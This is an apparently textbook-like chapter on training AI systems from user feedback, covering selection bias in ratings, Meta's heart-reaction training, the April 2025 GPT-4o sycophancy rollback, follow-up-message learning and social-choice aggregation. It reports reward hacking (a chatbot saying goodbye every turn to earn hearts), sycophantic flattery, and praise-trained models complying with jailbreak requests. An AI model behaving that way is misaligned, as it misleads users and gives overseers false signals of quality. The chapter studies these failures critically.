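Accepted suggestions need some care with the numbers. If a coding assistant earned a point for each accepted suggestion and lost nothing for a rejected one, it would do best to interrupt constantly. Suppose its designer wants it to make a suggestion only when the programmer is at least 40% likely to accept. The designer can give 0.6 for an acceptance, −0.4 for a rejection and 0 for staying silent. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

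0.6p − 0.4(1 − p) = p − 0.4

which is positive only when p is above 0.4. The assistant now knows when to keep quiet, but it still has a reason to prefer easy suggestions, such as a closing bracket, to a useful function that the programmer might turn down. And the programmer accepts a suggestion before running the code, so an accepted line with a bug in it earns the full 0.6.

Edits come later and give more detail about what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) cites earlier work that learned people's preferences from their edits to a model's drafts. But a score based on the amount of change would treat a rewritten greeting as a bigger fault than one wrong digit in a drug dose. If a draft is so bad that the person discards it, there are no edits to learn from.

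### Who responds and who stays silent

All these signals suffer from *selection bias*, because the people who respond differ from the people who don't. Suppose a new version of a chatbot pleases 300 of the 1,000 people who try it and disappoints the other 700. If 10% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and only 2% of the disappointed users press thumbs-down, the chatbot receives 30 thumbs-up and 14 thumbs-down, even though most users were disappointed.

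| Opinion of the new version | People | Share who press a button | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 300 | 10% | 30 up |
| Disappointed | 700 | 2% | 14 down |

The developer sees 44 ratings, 68% of them positive, for a version that disappointed 70% of its users. With a million users, it would see 44,000 ratings, and 68% would still be positive. Dividing each count by its response rate would recover the true numbers of satisfied users (30 / 0.10 = 300) and disappointed users (14 / 0.02 = 700), but the developer doesn't know the response rates. To find them, it would have to survey a random sample of users and get most of them to answer.

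Training makes this worse, because the agent can change how often people respond. If only pleased users leave hearts, then

P(heart) = P(pleased) × P(heart, given that the user is pleased)

Suppose half of an agent's messages please the user, and one in 500 of those gets a heart. Then 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.1% of all messages get a heart. The agent could raise this rate to 0.128% by pleasing users with 64% of its messages. Training on hearts would reward it equally for reaching the same rate by still pleasing them with only half, but writing in a way that makes them more inclined to press the heart.

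The balance of praise and complaint also depends on how people give feedback. Sophie's teachers, who had a button for scoring, gave mostly positive scores. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise, while 26.5% retried the same request with a correction, clarification or complaint. These retries made up 83% of user messages after the fifth message of a conversation, because users who had got what they wanted or given up had already left.

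Praise does not always mean that an answer was good, either. Liu and colleagues studied WildChat and LMSYS, the latter collected from a site where people compare anonymous models. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in LMSYS came from people who were trying to get a model to ignore its safety training and encouraged it when it complied. An agent trained only to earn more praise would learn to comply with such requests.

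### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its chatbot on users' reactions. The figures are Meta's own, and nobody outside the company can repeat the live tests.

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart. About one message in 1,000 gets one, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations or personal writing. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to come back. If the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy talking to chatbots would probably both leave more hearts and return more often.

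The researchers then trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because at the natural rate a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". At that rate, 100,000 hearts come from roughly 100 million messages.

P[Love] was a very good predictor of heart rates. Its scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates those versions got from real users.

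They then added P[Love] to the reward and trained three versions of the same model, varying only the weight on P[Love]. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on feedback from paid annotators. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. Each version received at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
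|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies from the trained versions were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. They also included attempts to end the conversation. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes produced a goodbye at every turn, even though the user wasn't leaving. Replies from both trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline's. Han and colleagues call the repeated goodbyes *reward hacking*, which means behaviour that raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure.

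The goodbyes can't explain most of the gain, however. If messages with "bye" get hearts at twice the average rate, increasing their share by about 2 percentage points should raise the overall rate by only about 2%, not the observed 28%. Most of the rise probably came from the warmer tone. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may want a warmer tone. The benefit is less clear for someone with a tax question, because the model scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

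The smaller gain is also less certain than it looks. With a million prompts per version, the heart count rose from about 1,000 to 1,097, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 0.7% to 18.7%. The interval is calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send hundreds, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

P[Love] also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. Safety scores still fell in both trained versions. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which somewhat overstates its results.

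### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta changed one weight at a time, so it could see the effect of each change. OpenAI changed several things at once in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

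OpenAI's update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

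Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. The main reward gives a frank answer 3 points and a flattering one 2. User approval, multiplied by a weight w, adds 1 point for the frank answer and 4 for the flattering one. The totals are 3 + w and 2 + 4w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w is above 1/3. If w starts at 0 and two changes each add 0.2, the frank answer still scores higher when the developer tests each change separately, but the flattering answer scores higher when both changes bring w to 0.4.

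OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

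By Sunday 27 April, early use had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In it, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account, published on 2 May, said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also said that it would test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and announce even subtle updates.

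Both posts are the company's own account, and the second describes its explanation as an early assessment. Neither reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from user ratings. But user ratings clearly contributed to the decision to release the update. People in the A/B test could tell whether they liked an answer, but a rating given seconds after reading cannot reflect how the advice turned out. The expert testers knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, so they could judge it by that standard and not only by whether they liked its answers. Optimising for user approval can also produce behaviour aimed at the most susceptible users, which may barely affect the average rating.

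### Learning from what users type next

Users can explain what was wrong with an answer in a follow-up message, which they can't do with a thumbs-down. For example, a user who asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis has identified what the chart was missing.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used such messages to make preference pairs. Their program finds a follow-up that asks for an improvement, has the language model rewrite its answer, and records the rewrite as better than the original. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users in that experiment were simulated by a program that pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution. Human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so the complaints had a sound basis, whereas real users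 are sometimes wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested real complaints and got mixed results. They had GPT-4o mini write new answers to 20,000 requests for each training set, then trained smaller models on them. Some sets used random requests, and others used requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint. For one set, GPT-4o mini also saw the complaint. These are the results for the small model Vicuna-7B with requests from WildChat:

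| Training data | MT-Bench score | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same requests, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints in training improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. A second model, Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern, scoring 31.8 on WildBench with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

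Some of the noise comes from the program used to detect feedback. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's detections with their own labels for whole conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of measuring its value is at fault. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had a model insert errors into the answers. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Other models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 real complaints.

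| Model revising the answer | Errors inserted by a model: fixed without / with feedback | Real complaints: resolved without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% / 96% | 70% / 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 43% / 78% | 26% / 53% |

They then picked out the real cases in which only the revision with feedback resolved the complaint, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the right one 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. A developer who relied on this judge could conclude that feedback was useless when it had fixed the problem.

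The results for inserted errors are convincing, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The results for real complaints are weaker, because the researchers used a language model to judge whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its agreement with human annotators was poor (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). The study also measured how well models revise an answer, and better revisions don't guarantee a better model after training.

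Part of the disagreement is about whom the new answer is for. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is better for that person but may be worse for the next person who asks for pasta, in which case a judge would be right to prefer the original. When the researchers had a model remove such complaints, it kept only 48% of all complaints as relevant to everyone. Liu and colleagues did not separate personal complaints from generally relevant ones, which may help explain why their model did worse on detailed requests.

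Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-up messages without a judge or a reward model. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user repeats the instruction. The program now shows the model this second message alongside the original question, and checks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its first answer. (Strictly, it works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) Each token gets the score

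A = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If the first unnecessary word had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.06 with it, its score is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. The word "yes" remains likely with the complaint, so training lowers its probability little or not at all, whereas a teacher with a button could only have marked the whole answer as bad.

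The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Most scores rose slightly. Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a general test judged by a language model. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding requests. The method can in principle update a model after every message, but these experiments used old conversations with other models.

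Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model to maximise the current user's reward. The method itself therefore doesn't protect against users who want flattery or help with something harmful.

### What users notice

Users know things that no rater can look up. For example, a programmer who asked for a piece of code can report that it crashed, even if a rater would read it and find it plausible. Users also cost nothing per judgement. Meta's training data contained more than twice as many heart reactions as NVIDIA's dataset contained comparisons by paid raters, although a developer learns far more from each comparison than from each heart.

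Real requests are also more varied, though sometimes only slightly. Jin and colleagues gave higher scores to datasets whose requests differed more from one another. WildChat scored 0.865, and two datasets labelled by paid raters scored 0.751 and 0.848.

Users are most useful for showing developers what they didn't think to test. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests, but two days of ordinary use exposed its sycophancy. OpenAI also learned from the episode how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Raters working from a fixed set of prompts could not have discovered this.

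These strengths make user feedback better for finding faults than for setting the training target. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong, and an engineer can investigate the cause. P[Love] predicted hearts almost perfectly for models that had not been trained on it, and a developer could keep using it as a check before each release. Once a model is trained to raise the score, a high score is weaker evidence that users are satisfied.

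### Consent and privacy

People who contributed to WildChat knowingly shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models, but someone who ends a friendly chat with a heart may not think of it as training data. The heart reveals little about the person, but Meta's reward model also learned from up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Follow-up messages can reveal even more, because people often correct an answer by adding a fact about themselves, such as a diagnosis or a salary. Liu and colleagues warn that training on such conversations could leak private information.

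Agreeing to share a conversation is also different from agreeing to try a new personality. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It has since said it will sometimes offer new versions first to volunteer testers. Cobot's users had more direct control. They could type one command to keep themselves out of its social statistics and another to stop it from speaking aloud for a while.

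## Combining feedback from people who differ in skill and in wishes

One user thinks a cleaning robot is too loud, another wants it to finish quickly, and a third presses the wrong button. A developer training one agent for all three has to combine their feedback in a way that depends on why it differs. The system should rely more on people who are usually right if the difference is in skill, but if people want different things, nobody is wrong, and someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

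Standard training treats all differences in people's feedback as error. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three well-known RLHF projects, including InstructGPT, assumed that all feedback came from a single teacher, even though their raters and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

### Telling error from disagreement

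Suppose 70% of answers favour plan A over plan B. Everyone might want A but pick the wrong plan 30% of the time, or 70% of people might want A and 30% want B, with nobody making mistakes. Asking each person twice can distinguish the two cases. A person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in the first case, and always does in the second.

Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. If m is the share of answers that favour A, and V is the variance between people in their probability of choosing A, then

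share of repeated answers = m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

When m is 0.7, V ranges from 0 if everyone is alike to 0.21 if everyone has a fixed preference. If 79% of people repeat their answer, V is 0.105, half its maximum.

The test is also useful when the answers split evenly. Indifferent people who choose at random repeat their answer half the time, while people in two opposed camps always do. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report a related theoretical result in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell general indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

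A developer who tries this should leave time between the two questions and swap the order of the options, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. The test also can't detect consistent mistakes. The lay raters who failed to notice that a chatbot was endorsing one side of a quarrel would probably miss it again. To learn whether a stable answer is a mistake or a wish, the developer could point out the fact the person may have missed and see whether they change their mind.

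### Estimating who is reliable

Suppose for now that everyone wants the same thing and people differ only in skill. Freedman and colleagues estimate each teacher's reliability, β, from their answers to the same comparison. If P is how often a teacher picks the worse option, the choice formula gives

ln(1/P − 1) = β × (difference in value)

A teacher who is wrong 10% of the time gets 2.20, and one who is wrong 30% of the time gets 0.85. Both judged the same pair, so the unknown difference in value cancels out of the ratio, and the first teacher is about 2.6 times as reliable. Freedman and colleagues tested this on simulated teachers with β at 0.01 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to identify a teacher who answers almost at random, but probably not to rank two teachers of similar skill. The developer also has to know which option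 in the pair is worse.

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, estimate reliability without any known answers. In their multi-trainer system, several people say whether the agent's latest action was the best one available, and the program keeps a trust score for each person:

trust = (g + 1) / (g + h + 2)

Here g is the accumulated evidence that the person was right and h the evidence that they were wrong. A newcomer's trust score starts at 0.5. To settle a question, the program combines a vote weighted by trust with an estimate from Bayes' rule. It applies Bayes' rule as policy shaping does, but uses each person's trust score instead of one fixed reliability. The program relies mostly on the vote at first and shifts towards the Bayesian estimate as evidence accumulates.

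For example, suppose Ann has a trust score of 0.9, and Ben and Cat have 0.6 each. Ann says the action was good, and the other two say it was bad. By weighted vote, the chance that it was good is 0.9/2.1 = 43%. By Bayes' rule, the chance is 80%, because "good" scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and "bad" scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If each person already has 18 points of evidence, the program gives the vote a weight of 0.1 and arrives at 76%, so it accepts Ann's answer. Its confidence is the difference between 76% and 24%, or about 0.53, so it adds 0.53 to Ann's g and to the others' h. If the same situation comes up again, it asks for new answers with probability 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

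Guo and colleagues tested the combination on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated trainers, each of whom answered a tenth of the questions. It was more accurate than a majority vote, a weighted vote or Bayes' rule alone, except when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. In that case, voting did slightly better. In a second simulation, five trainers taught an agent to cross a 10 × 10 grid without falling off a cliff. When the trainers were right 70% of the time on average, the agent learned about 90% of the best solution, compared with about 70% for an agent with one trainer. Asking again only when confidence was low took about a tenth as many queries as asking after every action.

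The method assumes that every question has a correct answer and that most trainers do better than chance. It can't check these assumptions, because it scores each trainer by how often they agree with the answer the group settled on. If most of the group share a misconception, the program will lower the score of the one person who knows better.

### When skill depends on the question

A single trust score also can't show that a teacher judges some things better than others. A nurse may be excellent at judging how a robot lifts a patient but poor at judging how it folds laundry. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore make β depend on both the teacher and the question. They simulated four teachers, each reliable for a different range of behaviour, and used PEBBLE, an existing RLHF algorithm, to train agents on two simulated tasks. The scores below are averages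 over five runs.

| Who answers | Which clips the program shows | Balancing a pole on a cart | Walking on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | Those it is unsure about | 396 | 259 |
| Best teacher for the question | Those it is unsure about | 756 | 890 |
| Best teacher for the question | Similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Best teacher for the question | A mixture of both | 794 | 939 |

Choosing the right teacher made a large difference, especially for walking. The choice of clips also matters, because no teacher specialises in comparing a lift with a folded shirt. Using similar clips avoids this problem, but they can be so alike that the program learns little from the answer, which may be why similar clips led to worse results on the pole task. The pole scores also varied widely between runs.

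The program in this study knew the simulated teachers' true β for every question, which no real system would, so the results show how much a perfect estimate would help. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest estimating expertise from how much a person's answers vary on similar questions, but say they had difficulty in their early attempts.

### Whom to ask next

It may seem obvious to ask the most reliable person available. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable teacher can be more informative, because their errors reveal how far apart two options are. Consider one pair of options that differ by 1 point and another that differ by 3:

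| Teacher | Picks the better option when the gap is 1 | Picks the better option when the gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 5 | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 82% |

The first teacher quickly shows which option is better, but we would need hundreds of answers to tell the small gap from the large one. The second teacher's error rate shows the difference much sooner.

How much more a person values one option than another can change what the agent should do. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends conferences to a student. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmark papers. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student and theory papers 1. If applied papers are worth 8, the first conference is better (6.6 against 5.6). If they are worth 6, the second is better (5.2 against 5.0). The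 student ranks the three kinds of paper in the same order either way, so even a professor who never errs could not settle the choice by comparing the kinds of paper.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers with known values of β from 0 to 4. The teachers compared restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. For each question, the program calculated which teacher's answer would most reduce its expected error. It first asked reliable teachers, to learn which features were good or bad, then less reliable ones, to learn how much each feature mattered. Over 100 questions, it learned more accurately than a program that always asked the most reliable teacher.

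*Active Teacher Selection* adds the cost of asking. At each step, the program either acts, for instance by recommending a conference, or pays a teacher to compare two items. It starts with each teacher's β and price, and keeps a probability for every possible set of values. After each answer, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then simulates many possible futures to look for the step that leads to the highest total value after costs. Across 20 simulated recommendation problems, it earned more than programs that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped.

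That comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the fixed-period programs learned from a professor with a β of 0.01, who would prefer a paper worth 8 to one worth 1 only 52% of the time. In a fairer test, the same planner queried a random teacher each time and usually failed to find the best conference, so the choice of teacher mattered.

Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests: a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory test at $62. Their program identified the best vaccine with few tests. A program that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it spent nothing on tests, but it did not learn which vaccine worked.

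### People are not a single β

These methods work only if people's errors follow the choice formula. If a teacher errs because of a bad camera angle, the error rate doesn't reflect the size of the gap, and a program that seeks out fallible teachers will learn something false.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of human feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. People have different knowledge and personalities, a doctor at work may judge more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone's energy and motivation can change during a session. They also criticise *B-Pref*, whose simulated teachers have more varied faults, because those faults aren't based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. Their position paper has no experiment, and they concede that more realistic models would probably make learning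 harder. Freedman and colleagues defend the Boltzmann formula because it captures one important fact, that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

Even if the formula described each person perfectly, it might not describe a group. Suppose half the raters click at random and the other half are always right. The better answer is then chosen 75% of the time, whether the worse one has a misplaced comma or recommends a fatal dose. A reward model fitted with β = 1 for everyone would give the two answers rewards that differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, in both cases. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not help, but estimating each rater's reliability separately would.

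Differences in what people want are a more serious problem, because all the methods above assume that people agree. Suppose three people want a quick robot and two want a quiet one, and all five answer consistently. In Guo and colleagues' system, the three win the first vote with 60%, so their trust scores rise to 0.55 and the other two people's scores fall to 0.45. If later questions divide them the same way, the scores drift towards 1 and 0. Once a person's score is below one half, Bayes' rule counts their vote as evidence for the opposite answer, so each vote against the noisy plan increases the program's confidence that the plan is right.

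Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of reliability may reflect a person's education, seniority or culture, and that a program that relies on them could stop asking some groups for feedback. They recommend auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the program distributes its questions.

### What one reward model does with different wishes

Suppose people answer without error and differ only in what they want:

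| Group | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of people | 1 | 0.9 |
| 45% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.945 |

A wins the comparisons by 55 to 45, even though the first group would barely notice the difference and the second would lose everything. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points.

Training can turn this narrow lead into near certainty. Halpern and colleagues give the standard result for a policy that maximises reward with a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

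new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × reward)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it gives A 55% of the time with k = 1, 88% with k = 10 and 98% with k = 20. The 45% who wanted B would then hardly ever get it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this as a case of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as who is answering. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly and harms the poorer ones a great deal.

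A better method of fitting the same comparisons would not solve the problem. If the 45% had valued A at 0.99 instead of 0, everyone would have made the same choices, but A would have had the higher average, at 0.9955. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Standard training does recover it in some cases, for example when people's differences from the average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer.

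They also prove what the reward model learns instead. With enough data and no restriction on its scores, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. With two answers, this is the majority's choice. With three, the result can be different. Add C, a rewording of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
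|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

B now ranks first, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. This sensitivity to near-copies matters in practice because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but a designer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

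The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 55% who prefer A claim to like C better than B, B's average falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 55%. A paid rater has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that detects hidden context by giving each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that the judgement depends on something missing from the data. They tested the model on a public Anthropic dataset of human judgements. Raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the researchers withheld these labels from the reward model. They then measured how often each reward model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training.

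| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, using the low end of each range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from caution, since the same model rated the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when it did not use the low end. Caution makes sense when one side of a disagreement is about safety, but in a matter of taste it could make a model avoid anything that a few people dislike. The study tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them.

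### Choosing a voting rule

If training already amounts to a vote, developers could at least choose the voting rule deliberately. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The theory can't settle which goal is right, but it can show what each rule favours. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which protects against a narrow majority but can reward bland answers. Maximising average value would help the poorer college applicants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it can give too much power to people with the most extreme preferences.

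Some rules take into account how evenly people benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's values together ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. To apply such a rule, a developer needs to know how strongly people feel. Collecting more comparisons per person can help, and so can measuring how long someone takes to answer, which gives some information about the strength of a preference.

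Halpern and colleagues accept the case for social choice but describe two ways in which training a language model differs from an election. First, people judge only a few of the endless answers a model can write, so the reward model has to generalise. Second, the goal is a trained policy rather than a ranking. A good voting rule can therefore fail in practice. Even if every rater prefers one answer to another, a reward model that scores answers from a limited set of features may reverse their order, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may not fit this one.

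*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy to do as well as possible against any rival policy when people compare their answers, instead of scoring answers on a single scale. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no answer beats both others. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. In the earlier example, it also keeps A ahead of B when someone adds the reworded answer C. But because A beats every rival there by 55 to 45, Nash learning always gives A, and the 45% never get an answer they prefer.

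Theory also supports the point about fallible teachers. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the best answer's average value exceeds the chosen answer's by a factor that grows as people become more reliable, because people who never err reveal only the order of their preferences, not their strength. With one comparison per person, no rule can prevent this growth, though Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee. Fitting an agent to each person would make a vote unnecessary on matters that affect only that person, but a shared model still needs common rules on matters such as dangerous requests.

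### Asking the public to write the rules

Another option is to ask people for general rules instead of judgements on particular answers. In *constitutional AI*, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's views on the principles and decide what to do when two principles conflict.

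Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals using Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the statements with broad support across groups into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

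Selecting rules by broad support works for questions on which people mostly agree. It leaves out rules that divide them, so on divisive questions the model's behaviour still depends on its developer and the rest of its training.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries for their views on model behaviour and compared them with its existing Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the Spec, and it revised some passages where they did not. The company decided which disagreements to act on, so the public had only an advisory role.

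## Fitting an agent to one person, within limits set by designers

*Personalisation* means fitting the reward or the policy to one user, so that private choices don't have to be put to a vote. The main difficulty is that one person gives little feedback. A company can buy thousands of judgements for a shared model, but few people will answer more than a handful of questions about their own cleaning robot.

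The main methods ask different things of the user:

| Method | What the user does | What the program keeps about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Tries a few ready-made policies and picks one | The choice |
| Inferred weights | Compares a few plans or answers | A weight for each feature the designer chose |
| Shared rewards | Compares a few plans or answers | A weight for each reward learned from other users |
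| Learned description | Compares a few plans or answers | A list of numbers that a neural network computes from the comparisons |
| Written profile | Describes their situation in words, or lets the product do it | The text |

### Choosing from a menu

A developer can train several policies in advance and let the user pick one. ChatGPT, for example, has offered preset personalities since 2025. The user doesn't need to know anything about weights, and the developer can test every policy before anyone uses it.

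A menu works better when its options cover more of the users' preferences. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a third plan, C, which takes 13 minutes and makes 20 points of noise. Plan C is the best of the three for anyone whose weight on noise is between 0.15 and 0.3. A user with w = 0.2 gets −17 from plan C and −18 from either of the others, so this user loses one point if C is left off the menu. Three options may be enough for a single trade-off, but if people differ on ten separate yes-or-no questions, a complete menu would need 1,024 policies.

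### Inferring the weights from a few answers

The program can instead ask the user to compare plans and work out the weight from the answers, using the same Bayesian reasoning that inverse reward design applies to designers. Suppose it starts with even odds on w = 0.1 and w = 0.5, and assumes that the user's β is 0.5. If w is 0.5, plan B is better than plan A by 9 points, and the user picks it 98.9% of the time. If w is 0.1, plan A is better by 3 points, and the user picks B by mistake 18.2% of the time. After the user picks B once,

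P(w = 0.5) = 0.989 / (0.989 + 0.182) = 84%

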